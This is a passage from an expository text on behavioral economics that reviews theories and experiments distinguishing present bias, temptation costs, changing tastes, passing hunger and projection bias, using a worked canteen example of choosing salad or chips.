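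The theories make different predictions in the case where λ is 0.2. This woman orders salad and eats it every week, but she would still be better off if the canteen stopped selling chips. A woman with a present bias and a β of 0.83 makes the same choices but wouldn't care whether the chips were there. Someone who feels no temptation wouldn't care either, because she judges a menu by its best dish. Gul and Pesendorfer also show that the wish for commitment and the ability to control oneself can vary independently, so a person who often asks others to hide the nuts may be rather good at resisting them.

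Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, suggest testing whether something tempts a person by offering her three alternatives in advance: the small early reward, the large late reward, or the freedom to decide when the time comes. If she strictly prefers being tied to the large reward over being free to choose, the small one is a temptation. They also show that for decisions with finitely many options and dates, quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a special case of their theory, in which temptation is so strong that the person always follows it. Their theory can therefore accommodate whatever choices a sophisticated person with a present bias makes in such cases, which makes it harder to refute. For investment, however, present bias predicts that people will hold only assets that are easy to cash in or only assets that are hard to cash in, whereas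 Gul and Pesendorfer's theory allows the mixture that people really hold.

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, looked for people who want to avoid a temptation that they expect to resist. Her subjects did a tedious task in a laboratory, and the temptation was to read a story while they worked. She asked them to rank having no access to the story, having to take it, and being free to choose. She then assigned these situations partly at random, so that some of those who preferred no access faced the choice anyway. Between a quarter and a third of the subjects ranked no access first, freedom to choose second and having to take the story last. When these people got the choice, virtually all of them declined the story, as they had expected.

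A person with a present bias, whether naive or sophisticated, would not strictly prefer to remove a story she was sure she wouldn't read. A few subjects may have ranked the situations carelessly. A subject who wasn't interested in the story could easily leave it alone, but she would have no reason to rank no access above freedom. So for many people, resisting seems to be unpleasant in itself, even when they succeed.

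Gul and Pesendorfer's central assumption, *set betweenness*, is more doubtful. Under this assumption, if one menu is at least as good as another, the two combined are no better than the first and no worse than the second. This holds if only the strongest temptation matters, but they concede that it can fail if temptations add up. For example, a woman who can cope with a counter selling salad and chips, or one selling salad and cake, may find a counter selling all three worse than either. It can also fail if she can't tell in advance what will tempt her. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the assumption is too restrictive for these reasons and develop a theory of temptation without it.

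### One person or several

In some of the theories, "selves" need only be a manner of speaking. He and Zhou (2021) chose the ungrammatical title *Who Are I* because the "I" stands for the many selves a person has over time, each a player in a game with the others. These selves are moments of one life, and dividing the life into shorter periods would produce more of them. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the game between their long-run and short-run selves has the same outcomes as a decision problem for one person who loses utility by exercising self-control. They add that one could equally well speak of a single self with two subsystems.

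They do think that the two subsystems have some basis in the brain. They cite a brain-scan study by McClure and colleagues (2004) that linked impulsive, short-term behavior and long-term planning to different areas. Even so, they call the fit with their theory crude. Different tasks, such as reading a letter and catching a ball, often involve different areas of the brain, and this doesn't mean that two selves perform them.

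The number of selves matters more for judging whether she is better off. For Strotz, removing the chips helps Monday's self and harms Friday's, so it is never a clear improvement. For Gul and Pesendorfer, there is only one woman, and she is better off without a temptation she didn't want to face. They say that if their theory implies smokers should prefer a higher cigarette tax, and smokers vote against it, the theory is wrong about smokers. Economists who assume a present bias usually take the person's earlier judgment as the standard, so they wouldn't count the same vote as evidence against their theory.

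### Who would want to be bound

*Commitment* means restricting one's own later options, or attaching a penalty to them, in advance. Suppose that on Monday the canteen offers not to sell the woman chips on Friday. She has no reason to accept if her values are going to change during the week and she doesn't know it, or if she expects to choose well on the day. But if she foresees that she will be tempted, whether because of a present bias or because resisting is hard, she should want to accept. For this reason, many economists have treated a demand for commitment as the best sign that a reversal is a failure of self-control and not a change of mind.

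The canteen example leaves out an exception. A person may foresee a real change in her values and disapprove of it. A young doctor who fears that she will care less about the poor once she is rich might sign away part of her future income now. She does this to bind a later self with different values, not to resist temptation. Such a change is very unlikely over a week but a real possibility over thirty years.

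Turning down commitment is weaker evidence that a person has no present bias. As Dean notes, a naive person with a present bias doesn't want commitment. And a person who knows about her bias may have good reasons to stay free. Suppose that on some Fridays the woman has missed breakfast, and that chips are then worth 10 − 8 = 2 to her, even as she judges it on Monday. If her β is 0.7 and she stays free, she takes the chips every Friday, gaining 2 on the hungry Fridays and losing 2 on the others. If the canteen refuses her, she gets 0 every time. She should therefore accept the offer if fewer than half of her Fridays are hungry ones and turn it down if more than half are, although her present bias is the same in both cases.

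### What people do when they get the offer

People do restrict their own choices, and some pay to do so. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) cite Wertenbroch's finding that shoppers buy tempting goods in small packs even when large ones cost less per unit, and an experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch in which many students chose to set themselves deadlines for class assignments. The deadlines are better evidence, because shoppers may buy small packs just to save space, whereas a student who is sure she will work on time gains nothing by making an early deadline binding.

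In the best-known field experiment, described in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin surveyed 1,777 current and former customers of a Philippine bank, then offered a special savings account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Customers who opened the account could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, so the withdrawal restriction was its only special feature. Of the 710 customers, 202 (about 28 percent) opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among the customers offered the account than in the control group.

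In the survey, the researchers had asked people to choose between hypothetical smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. Women who were more impatient about the present than about the future were more likely to open the account, as one would expect if they had a present bias and knew it. But a locked account also keeps money away from a husband or a cousin who asks for a loan, and a woman who wants protection from her relatives may have no trouble resisting temptation. The experiment also shows little about the 72 percent who declined. Some may have been naive about their own bias, and others may have needed the money within reach.

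*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) raised a more basic doubt. The study involved 1,248 members of a gym in the United States. In a typical offer, members chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they went to the gym on at least 12 days in the next four weeks. A member who chooses the conditional $80 can't gain any money by it, so it seems she must want the pressure. Many members took such contracts, and those who did exercised more.

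The researchers then offered contracts for going to the gym less often, such as one that paid $80 only to members who went on fewer than 12 days. About half of the people who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer, though hardly anyone can want to be pushed in both directions. The most likely explanation is that people judge unfamiliar contracts imprecisely. Someone who sees little difference between two offers will sometimes choose the worse one, and if that is a commitment, an economist will count her as having a self-control problem. Some members may also have agreed because a contract sounded like a good thing.

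Two further results support the same conclusion. Whether members took up a contract had little to do with how much present bias they showed or believed they had. And when the researchers gave some members information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. A penalty is attractive only if it will work, so a member who realizes that she will probably miss the target even with $80 at stake should keep the unconditional money.

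Other evidence gives slightly more support to treating demand for commitment as a sign of bias. In an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, people divided tedious work between dates. Strack and Taubinsky report that the subjects who wanted commitment tended to have lower estimates of β. They take this as evidence of some lasting differences between people, but they also show that adding the subjects' commitment choices to the data still doesn't determine β, because uncertainty leads people with a bias to decline commitments and noise leads people without one to accept them.

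It also helps to watch what people do when they can get out of a commitment. In *Revising Commitments*, Giné, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) had people in rural Malawi divide a future sum of money between an earlier and a later date, and later let them change the division. Those who had shown a present bias in an earlier survey were more likely to move money to the earlier date. So were those whose first payment was closer, which the researchers had varied at random. This effect of timing fits present bias better than a lasting change in values, which there is no particular reason to expect just before a payment. Household shocks, such as an illness, and the wishes of the husband or wife had little to do with the changes. However, researchers can count only the shocks they ask about, and a family may need money for other reasons.

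These results suggest asking the woman at the canteen about two restrictions instead of one. On a Monday, someone could offer her a counter that refuses her chips on Friday and, separately, one that refuses her salad. If she accepts both, she is probably being agreeable or hasn't thought about it. If she accepts only the refusal of chips, and does so again when it costs her a little money, she very likely expects to want something on Friday that she would rather not have. We couldn't work out her β from her answer. To distinguish present bias from the effort of resisting temptation, we would also need to know whether she still wanted the refusal in weeks when she was sure she would eat the salad. If she turns down both, she may be naive, she may want to keep her options open in case she misses breakfast, or she may have nothing to be protected from.

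## Testing whether tastes changed between two dates

A woman who turns down every restriction on her lunch may have come to like chips more. Suppose she has no present bias and no ordinary discounting, so β and δ are both 1. On Monday the chips are worth 6 − 8 = −2 to her, so she orders the salad. During the week, the pleasure she gets from chips rises from 6 to 8.4. On Friday they are worth 8.4 − 8 = 0.4, so she asks for them.

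A woman whose tastes have stayed the same but whose β is 0.7 also arrives at 0.4, so even a precise measure of how much each woman wants the chips on Friday would not distinguish them.

### Asking about the Friday after

Asking each of them on Friday to choose lunch for the following Friday would tell them apart. If her tastes have changed for good, next Friday's chips are also worth 8.4 − 8 = 0.4, and she picks chips. If she has a present bias, they are worth −1.4, the same as this Friday's chips were worth on Monday, and she picks salad.

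The same question detects a lasting loss of patience, such as a fall in her δ from 0.9 to 0.7. Friday's chips are again worth 0.4, but this time the 0.7 applies between any two neighboring days, not just between today and tomorrow. Next Friday's chips are worth 0.7⁷ × 0.4, or about 0.03, which is still positive, so she picks chips.

A woman who wants chips only because she missed breakfast may also pick salad for next Friday, since she expects to have eaten by then. An answer of "salad" is therefore consistent with present bias, a divided self or passing hunger, and only "chips" points to a lasting change in her tastes.

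An answer of "chips" isn't conclusive either, because someone with chips on her tray may not want to seem inconsistent. Asking her again the following Monday would help. If her tastes have changed, she should still order chips for Friday.

Someone could also have asked her on the first Monday what she wanted for lunch that day. If she were present-biased, she would have chosen chips then too. The answers to all four questions follow.

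| | Monday, for Monday | Monday, for Friday | Friday, for Friday | Friday, for next Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias (β = 0.7) | chips | salad | chips | salad |
| Lasting change of taste | salad | salad | chips | chips |
| Hungry on Friday only | salad | salad | chips | salad |

The two middle answers, the order and the lunch, are the same in every row. The outer two answers together separate all three cases, unless she was also unexpectedly hungry on Monday. Her answers would then match those of a present-biased woman.

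### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Economists usually put such questions in terms of money. Take any two sums, x and y, any two delays, a and b, and any number of days k, and consider three statements about a person:

- *First:* today, she finds x after a days exactly as good as y after b days.
- *Planned:* today, she finds x after k + a days exactly as good as y after k + b days.
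- *Final:* k days from now, she finds x after a further a days exactly as good as y after a further b days.

Her preferences are *stationary* if First and Planned are always both true or both false, *time invariant* if the same holds for First and Final, and *time consistent* if it holds for Planned and Final.

Halevy proved that any two of these properties imply the third. Stationarity means that First agrees with Planned, time invariance means that First agrees with Final, and time consistency means that Planned agrees with Final. If any two of these hold, all three choices agree, so the third property holds too. This is true for every such comparison, whatever the sums, delays and starting date.

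The three-line proof undermines a common research method. Most experiments on present bias ask all their questions on one day. They compare First with Planned, find that people are more impatient about the near future, and conclude that these people will go back on their plans. But going back on a plan means that Final differs from Planned, and these experiments don't measure Final. The conclusion follows only if First and Final agree, so inferring present bias from one-date data assumes that tastes did not change.

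A *revision design*, in which a person makes a choice in advance and chooses again when the time comes, can detect a reversal but can't on its own show why it happened. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, considers a man who has no present bias (his true β is 1) but becomes less patient as the weeks pass. If he doesn't allow for this change when he plans, a researcher using a revision design will see him go back on his plan and estimate a β below 1. If he does allow for it, he will keep to his plans, but a researcher who questions him on a single date will find him more impatient about the distant future than about the near future and estimate a β above 1.

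Schwarz objects that time invariance is a stronger assumption than it looks. His occasional wine drinker violates it even though the man's tastes haven't changed, because "wine today" means something different after a day with wine. Schwarz argues that Halevy tacitly assumes that a thing's value doesn't depend on what comes before and after it, although Halevy denies imposing such a restriction. If each option includes the days around it, the proposition no longer follows. A failure of time invariance therefore shows only that something relevant differed between the two dates, which may have been the woman's values, the state of her stomach, or what she had for dinner on Thursday.

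### Halevy's experiment

Halevy went to the weekly tutorials of first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia to observe all three properties in the same people. The students had to attend anyway, so they could collect a later payment without making an extra trip and had less reason to doubt that it would come.

Each student filled in lists of choices between an earlier and a later payment. On each line of the first list, she chose between $100 now and a sum in a week, which rose from $99 to $110 in one-dollar steps. The line where she switched to the later payment showed how much money she required to wait a week. In a second list, the one-week wait began in four weeks. Two more lists repeated these choices with $10 in place of $100. Four weeks later, the students filled in the lists for immediate payment again.

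In Halevy's main experiment, which left him with 117 usable subjects, the students knew that they would choose again, and a coin toss decided whether they were paid for the earlier or the later choice. A student could have given matching answers just to hedge against the coin toss. So in another experiment, with 59 subjects and a gap of five weeks, he told the students only that there would be a second part, and paid them according to their later choices. This removed the reason to hedge, but the surprise may have made them wonder what the experimenter wanted. The two experiments gave similar results, so neither problem seems to have mattered much.

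The table gives the shares for the $100 lists. The prices are invented examples of each pattern, in the order First, Planned, Final.

| Properties that hold | Example of prices for a week's wait | Main experiment (117) | Second experiment (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $104, $104, $104 | 35% | 37% |
| Time consistency only | $108, $104, $104 | 13% | 5% |
| Time invariance only | $108, $104, $108 | 10% | 10% |
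| Stationarity only | $104, $104, $108 | 21% | 20% |
| None | $104, $106, $108 | 21% | 27% |

About 48 percent of the students in the main experiment and 42 percent in the second were time consistent (the sum of the first two rows). Ignoring differences of a single line on the list raises these figures to almost 60 and 56 percent.

Standard models of present bias describe people who are non-stationary but time invariant. Only 12 of the 117 students fit that description, and 9 of them were more patient about the near future than about the distant one, which is the opposite of present bias. Only the other 3 behaved as the models predict (5 of the 59 in the second experiment). A present-biased student who marked one line carelessly would be classified differently, but the count is still only 3 when differences of one line are ignored.

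Twice as many students, 25 of the 117, were stationary but time varying. An economist who had seen only their first day's answers would have called them exponential discounters and expected them to keep their plans. Eighteen of them had become less patient by the time the payment was due. The students on average also became less patient, wanting $103.68 to wait a week when the experiment began and $104.92 four weeks later.

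### Trust, cash and the use of money

Halevy suggests two ordinary explanations rather than concluding that the students' values changed in four weeks. The first is that some students may not have trusted the experimenter to pay. A student with this doubt resembles Sozou's person facing an unknown risk. She is most impatient about the coming week, but if the money is still on offer a month later, she sticks to her plan. This could explain some of the students who were consistent without being stationary.

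The second is a shortage of cash. Someone short of cash wants the money now, almost regardless of what she would get for waiting. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment on at least one of their two lists for immediate $100 payments. If the reason had been a strong and stable present bias, they should have done so both times, but only 4 of the 25 gave time-invariant answers. These 25 students included 18 of the 37 who went back on their plans in the direction of present bias. Those 18 may have been short of money, but the other 19 showed no such extreme need. Lack of cash doesn't explain everything, since 15 of the 53 remaining students with stationary answers were still inconsistent.

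Some researchers doubt that choices about money can reveal present bias, since people need not spend a payment on the day they receive it. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found that people were inconsistent about when to do tedious work but consistent about when to receive money. Halevy isn't persuaded by the comparison, because the subjects made their first decisions about work in a laboratory and the later ones online. He also thinks that the way the experiment randomly selected which choice counted could have produced inconsistency by itself.

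His reply may explain the difference between work and money in that study, but his own lists would still miss present bias if it affects consumption and hardly affects payments. So his results are much better evidence that time invariance fails than that present bias is rare.

### Repeating the test elsewhere

*Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (Janssens, Kramer and Swart, 2017) reports a field experiment with 240 adults from farming households in Kwara State, Nigeria. Many farmers in Nigeria can't borrow even a little money, whereas students in Vancouver usually can. The participants divided ten vouchers between "tomorrow" and "in one month", and did the same for dates two and three months away. Two months later, the interviewers came back unannounced, showed them their choices for the later pair of dates, and let them choose again. The vouchers were worth up to about three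 days' work.

The pattern was very close to Halevy's. About 37 percent of the participants satisfied all three properties, 19 percent were time consistent but not stationary, and 20 percent were stationary but not time consistent. The remaining 24 percent violated both stationarity and time consistency, and no more than 10 percent violated both in the direction of present bias.

Janssens and colleagues could test the explanation that Halevy could only suggest, because the interviewers had also asked the households about their finances every week. Among participants who had little access to informal credit and had lost more than 80 percent of their wealth between the two rounds, 47 percent were stationary at first and then moved money to the earlier date, compared with 18 percent of everyone else. A farmer who plans to wait, loses most of his savings and then asks for the money early makes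 the same choices as someone with present bias.

The design makes present bias slightly harder to detect. The earliest payment came the next day, so a bias limited to same-day payments would not have shown up.

In Denmark the change went the other way. Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024), in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, questioned 413 people from a nationally representative sample in 2009 and 182 of them again in 2010, and corrected their estimates for who chose to take part. In 2009, the average β was 1.002, which means no present bias. From that year's answers alone, one would have predicted that Danes keep their plans. But the average annual discount rate fell from 10.9 percent to 7.5 percent between the two rounds, and Harrison and colleagues reject time consistency for the population. On these estimates, a typical Dane who had planned to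 take the earlier of two payments a year apart might decide to wait when the time came, which is hard to describe as giving in to temptation.

With only two rounds, a researcher can't tell a steady trend from random variation. So Wiegand, Michael Kuhn and Steven Holloway surveyed 153 students at the University of Oregon seven times in twelve weeks. The students chose between tickets for an earlier and a later prize draw. When the researchers assumed, as is usual, that tastes were fixed, they found a small but statistically significant present bias. After allowing for changing tastes, they found that the students had become steadily less patient during the study, which accounted for 72 percent of the inconsistency.

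Wiegand doesn't think people keep losing patience indefinitely. The trend may have been specific to those students in those weeks, or repeatedly answering the same questions may have caused it. The stakes were also very low. The 242 tickets on offer for the later draw gave about a 1 in 400 chance of winning $300, worth 73 cents on average. A student who has stopped caring about 73 cents may well click on the earlier draw.

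### Twenty minutes of noise

In an experiment at the University of Bologna, Casari and Dragone (2015, *Choice reversal without temptation*) used an annoying noise instead of money. Students had to listen to it through headphones for 20 minutes, either at once, in two weeks or in four weeks. They ranked the three dates, and the roll of a die then picked one, with better odds for the dates they had ranked higher. After two weeks, those who hadn't yet listened ranked the remaining two dates again. Students couldn't save the noise or trade it, so the experimenters knew exactly when each one would hear it.

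This task is useful because discounting alone cannot produce a reversal. A person who discounts the future, whether exponentially or with a present bias, should always put off a fixed nuisance as long as possible. Twenty minutes in four weeks weigh less than twenty minutes in two weeks, and the later twenty minutes still weigh less once two weeks have passed.

About two thirds of the 161 students who completed the experiment wanted to listen immediately. Among the 90 who gave both rankings, 41 percent violated stationarity, 39 percent violated time invariance and 22 percent violated time consistency. So answers change between dates even when the choice is about an experience rather than a payment.

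Many students probably disliked waiting for the noise. Such dread would explain why they wanted to hear it early, but not why some changed their minds. A person with both dread and a present bias might plan to get the noise over with and then put it off when the day came. Of the 72 students who had preferred the second session to the last one, 13 put it off. But present bias can't explain why 7 of the 18 who had preferred to wait until the last session brought the noise forward.

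Casari and Dragone think the students were unsure how unpleasant the noise would be on a given day. This fits their finding that 44 of 114 students bid money for the right to revise their ranking.

### How long the changes last

A failure of time invariance may reflect a bad day or a new outlook on life, and only the second is a change in preferences. Finding out which is more common requires asking people repeatedly. In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015), Meier and Sprenger gave people at a free tax-filing center in Boston the same 22 choices about money in 2007 and again in 2008. From 1,446 sets of usable answers, they estimated an average β of about 0.71 in both years. This supports the usual assumption of time invariance for the population as a whole, since a shared drift in one direction would have moved the average.

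Individuals' choices were less stable. Of the people who took part in the first year, 203 came back and gave usable answers both times. They made the same choice in 73 percent of cases, and the correlation between their choices in the two years was 0.46. Psychologists would consider this fairly high for single answers given a year apart, but it still allows for considerable change. Meier and Sprenger found little in the tax records to explain whose answers changed. Changes in income, employment, family size and tax refunds did not predict it, and the researchers suspect that much of the variation was error.

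This seems to conflict with the results from Nigeria, but a tax return covers a whole year and wouldn't show that a person ran out of cash and recovered within weeks. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022), a study that questioned 2,266 people daily during 2020, found that their patience and time consistency changed from day to day with the number of Covid-19 patients in the country's hospitals. Comparisons of averages between longer periods had suggested no change. Most of the daily changes were presumably temporary, since the number of patients rose and fell.

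Lasting changes in taste do occur. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) uses a household survey that was under way in Italy when an earthquake struck in 2009. People in the affected area interviewed within weeks after the earthquake gave much less patient answers than people interviewed earlier that year. Their answers were still less patient in 2011 and 2013. Those the survey could still follow in 2020 remained impatient on average, but there were too few of them to be sure.

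These were survey answers, not choices with real money, and a family that has lost its house may need money quickly for years without caring any less about the future. Still, a change that appears within weeks and lasts four years is what a change in preferences should look like, so a short interval between plan and choice doesn't rule one out. But the woman at the canteen did not experience an earthquake between Monday and Friday. After an ordinary week, it makes sense to check first whether something was different about that Friday.

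## Ruling out new information and passing circumstances

The most common difference between one Friday and another is how hungry she is. Suppose she misses breakfast on one Friday in four, and that chips then give her 8.4 units of pleasure, compared with 5.2 on other Fridays. On Monday she doesn't know which kind of Friday is coming, so she expects 0.25 × 8.4 + 0.75 × 5.2 = 6 units. The chips still do 8 units of damage, so their expected value is −2 and she orders the salad. If she misses breakfast that Friday, the chips are worth 8.4 − 8 = 0.4 and she asks for them. Otherwise they are worth −2.8 and she eats the salad.

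The margin of 0.4 is the same as for the woman with a β of 0.7 and for the woman who had come to like chips more. But this woman is consistent. If the order form had allowed it, she would have written "salad, or chips if I miss breakfast" on Monday and stuck to it.

In a year she goes back on about 13 of her 52 orders, always switching from salad to chips. The switches all go in that direction only because she always orders salad, so their direction isn't evidence of weakness.

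If she also has a present bias, her choices may not change. With a β of 0.7, Saturday's damage counts as 5.6 on Friday, so the chips come out 2.8 ahead when she is hungry and 0.4 behind when she isn't. She therefore eats the same lunches as the woman without the bias. She would take the chips every Friday only if β were below 0.65. Even years of counting her reversals can't show whether she has a β of 0.7 or no present bias.

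### Two hundred employees and a free snack

In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen studied hunger and delay together. They offered employees at banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam a choice of free snacks, to be delivered in a week. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. They approached some people just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry again, and promised to come back at one of those two times. A week later they returned and asked everyone which snack they wanted to have right then. Many people felt they ought to take what they had chosen before, but the researchers told them they could have any of the snacks.

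The table gives the share of each group of 50 who chose an unhealthy snack. The last column is calculated from the switching rates that Read and van Leeuwen report.

| When choosing in advance | When the snack came | Unhealthy, in advance | Unhealthy, on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Just fed | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Just fed | 42% | 82% |
| Just fed | Just fed | 26% | 70% |

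Overall, half of the people chose a healthy snack in advance, and 17 percent did on the day. Later authors usually round the 17 percent to 20. About 70 people switched from fruit to an unhealthy snack, and about 5 switched the other way.

Hunger affected the advance choices in two ways. People who would be hungry when the snack came ordered more unhealthy snacks, which is reasonable if that is what they want when hungry. But people who were hungry when they ordered also chose more unhealthy snacks, although that hunger would have passed by the time the snack came a week later.

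Read and van Leeuwen argue that misjudged hunger can't explain the large shift on the day. People in the first and last rows were, on average, as hungry when they ordered as when they ate, so they could tell from their present appetite what they would want. Yet the share choosing unhealthy snacks in the last row rose from 26 to 70 percent. The researchers compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, and who know how strong the craving is because they are feeling it.

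This argument deals with differences in hunger between groups, but a person's hunger also varies from day to day. Someone who orders after a big lunch one week may have eaten only a sandwich the next. Time of day is the experiment's best measure of appetite, but it is a rough one.

### Projecting today's appetite onto next week

Letting today's hunger influence next week's order is a mistake about one's own future tastes. Loewenstein, O’Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, proposed that such mistakes follow a general pattern, which they call *projection bias*. People understand in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. In the simplest version, a person predicts that something will be worth

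(1 − α) × its true value in her future state + α × its value in her present state

Here α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0 she predicts correctly, and if it is 1 she expects to feel exactly as she does now.

Loewenstein and colleagues interpret the first and last rows of the table as people's true preferences when hungry and when fed. The two middle rows lie between them, as projection bias predicts. Treating the percentages as utilities, which is crude, gives an α of about 0.3 for people who ordered while hungry and about 0.4 for those who had just eaten.

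Now suppose the woman at the canteen knows on Monday that she will miss breakfast on Friday because of an early meeting. She has just eaten, so chips would give her 5.2 units of pleasure now. With an α of 0.3, she predicts that on Friday they will give her 0.7 × 8.4 + 0.3 × 5.2 = 7.44. That is less than the damage of 8, so she orders the salad. On Friday the chips would give her 8.4, so she asks for them instead.

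She was wrong on Monday about how good the chips would be, so by her own values Monday's order was the mistake. She has learned no new fact about Friday, she gives no extra weight to the present, and her tastes are the same as they always are when she misses breakfast. A helper who held her to Monday's order, believing that she had a present bias, would be holding her to a choice based on a wrong prediction.

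Projection bias can push in either direction, depending on the person's state when she orders. It should lead people who order while hungry, for a time when they will have eaten, to order too many unhealthy snacks and later switch to fruit. In the third row of the table, which covers this case, none of those who had ordered an unhealthy snack switched, while 69 percent of those who had ordered fruit did. Projection bias helps explain what people ordered, but not why they shifted toward unhealthy snacks on the day.

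People also seem to mispredict their tastes when those tastes depend on what they own or are used to. Loewenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which people imagined owning a coffee mug and said what they would sell it for. When they later received the mug, they wanted more for it than they had predicted.

Over longer periods, projection bias can combine with a genuine preference change. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a stressed student who starts smoking and plans to quit when she graduates. By then she is addicted, so her tastes have changed and she keeps smoking. Her plan fails because she underestimated that change when she made it. Loewenstein and colleagues also show that people can save less than they planned for a similar reason, even if they have no present bias. As they get used to spending more, they want to spend more than they had planned.

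### What a consistent person's choices can look like

Read and van Leeuwen took the shift toward unhealthy snacks as proof that people were inconsistent. Strack and Taubinsky, in the version of their work published in 2026, prove how much more a researcher would need to see before drawing that conclusion. They study *identification*, which is whether ideal, unlimited data of a given kind would settle the matter. If such data would not, a larger experiment of the same kind won't either.

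In their model, a person ranks some options in advance and ranks them again when the time comes. Her later ranking depends on her state that day, for example whether she is hungry or full. The researcher can't observe this state but knows exactly how often each later ranking occurs, as if he had watched her on infinitely many Fridays.

She counts as consistent if we can assign a utility to every option in every state so that her later ranking in each state follows that state's utilities, and her advance ranking follows the average utilities, with each state weighted by how often it occurs. The woman who sometimes misses breakfast passes this test, since the weighted average of her −2.8 and 0.4 is −2.

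The main result concerns options that lie along a line, such as how much of a job to do today. A ranking of such options is *single-peaked* if the options get worse the further they are from the person's favorite on either side. With such a ranking, someone who most wants to do half the job today would rather do 60 percent than 70. If there are only two options, every strict ranking is single-peaked.

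Strack and Taubinsky prove that if the later rankings are strict and single-peaked and the researcher knows the whole advance ranking, only what they call a *sure direct preference reversal* rules out consistency. In such a reversal, the person ranks a pair of options one way in advance and the opposite way in every state that can occur later. If the researcher knows only parts of the rankings, a chain of comparisons that contradict each other can also rule out consistency.

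A sure reversal is enough because chips that are better on every possible Friday are also better on average, so a consistent woman would have ordered them.

Nothing less is enough, because a ranking shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. Suppose a woman orders salad every Monday and asks for chips on 99 Fridays out of 100. We can assume that chips are better by 1 unit on those 99 Fridays and that salad is better by 100 units on the remaining one. The average advantage of the chips is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so she is right to order salad. This holds however rare the exception is, as long as salad's advantage on that Friday is large enough.

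With more than two options, utilities that work for one pair might not work for another. Strack and Taubinsky therefore compare the set of utility assignments that fit the advance ranking with the set that can arise as averages of utilities fitting the later rankings. Both sets are convex, so if they don't overlap, a flat surface separates them. Strack and Taubinsky use this surface to construct two lotteries over the options, such that the person must prefer one in advance and the other in every later state.

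They then reduce the lotteries to single options, starting with the option the person likes least in advance. If that option beats some other option in every later state, the pair is a sure reversal. If it doesn't, single-peakedness lets them lower its average utility as far as they like without changing the average of any other option. The option then can't be part of the lotteries, so they drop it and repeat the argument with the remaining options until a single reversed pair is left.

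This last step can fail when the options don't lie along a line, as with several different dishes. Strack and Taubinsky give an example with six options and two states. No pair is surely reversed, but in both states the person prefers an equal chance of options 1, 3 and 5 to an equal chance of options 2, 4 and 6, and in advance they prefer the opposite. No consistent person could have those rankings. This hardly helps in practice, because in the usual statistical models of such choices every option is sometimes a person's favorite, and such data always fit a consistent person.

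Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment comparing advance and later choices that found people who chose one option in advance were certain to switch later. In Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, at most 82 percent of those who had ordered fruit in any group switched.

### How lopsided a shift can be

This result applies to Strack and Taubinsky's imaginary snackers, some of whom order the healthy snack in case they feel gorged on the day. It also applies to Read and van Leeuwen's real subjects, about 100 of whom ordered fruit and about 71 of whom then switched. Suppose all 100 had consistent preferences and were in the same position when they ordered. Then fruit was the right order only if the 29 who still wanted it on the day wanted it, on average, more than 2.4 times as strongly as the others wanted something else. The required ratio is only about 1.6 for people who had just eaten on both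 occasions and 4.5 for those who were hungry both times, though the latter figure comes from 11 people.

A ratio of 1.6 is plausible, but it is harder to see why hungry people who want an apple would want it 4.5 times as strongly as other hungry people want a chocolate bar. This is a judgment about how people feel, though, which their choices don't show.

The passing circumstance can also be a temporary change in a person's patience. Chatterjee and Garrett discuss Ainslie's finding that most adults would rather have $50 now than $100 in two years, while almost nobody prefers $50 in four years to $100 in six. Suppose a person's discount factor for a two-year wait is 0.4 with a probability of three quarters and 0.9 otherwise. When the $50 is available immediately, he takes it three times out of four, because at a factor of 0.4 the later $100 is worth only $40 to him. When both payments are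 years away, he doesn't know how patient he will be, so he uses the average factor of 0.525. The later $100 is then worth $52.50 to him, and he prefers to wait for it. His choices fit Ainslie's finding even though he has no present bias.

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes the same point about a well-known example of Thaler's. Most people prefer one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but they prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. These answers don't show a present bias if an apple is worth more to people today than tomorrow, perhaps because they are hungry now. To infer present bias, a researcher has to assume something about how the value of an apple can vary.

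### One set of choices and many values of β

Researchers who are sure that people have some present bias may still want to know how strong it is. Many experiments measure this by estimating β from how people divide tedious work between two dates. Strack and Taubinsky show how much these estimates depend on what people learn between the advance choice and the later one.

Their example resembles the results of Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger. A person divides one unit of work between an earlier and a later date. In advance, she plans to split it evenly. When the earlier date comes, she chooses again and does 45 percent of the work that day on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The unpleasantness of doing a share x of the work is x^γ multiplied by that date's *burden*, which is higher if she is busy or tired. If γ (gamma) is 2, doing twice as much work in one day is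 four times as unpleasant. The researcher knows γ, which should make her choices easier to interpret.

On the earlier date, her best choice of x satisfies

(γ − 1) × log(x / (1 − x)) = log(expected later burden / today's burden) + log β

The even split in advance shows that she expected the two burdens to be equal. If she learns nothing new, the middle term is 0, and with γ at 2, a split of 45 to 55 implies a β of 45/55, or about 0.82. Researchers usually get the same figure by assuming that she learns both burdens on the earlier date and that the burdens are independent and equally uncertain, so the surprises cancel out on average. But other assumptions fit the same choices exactly.

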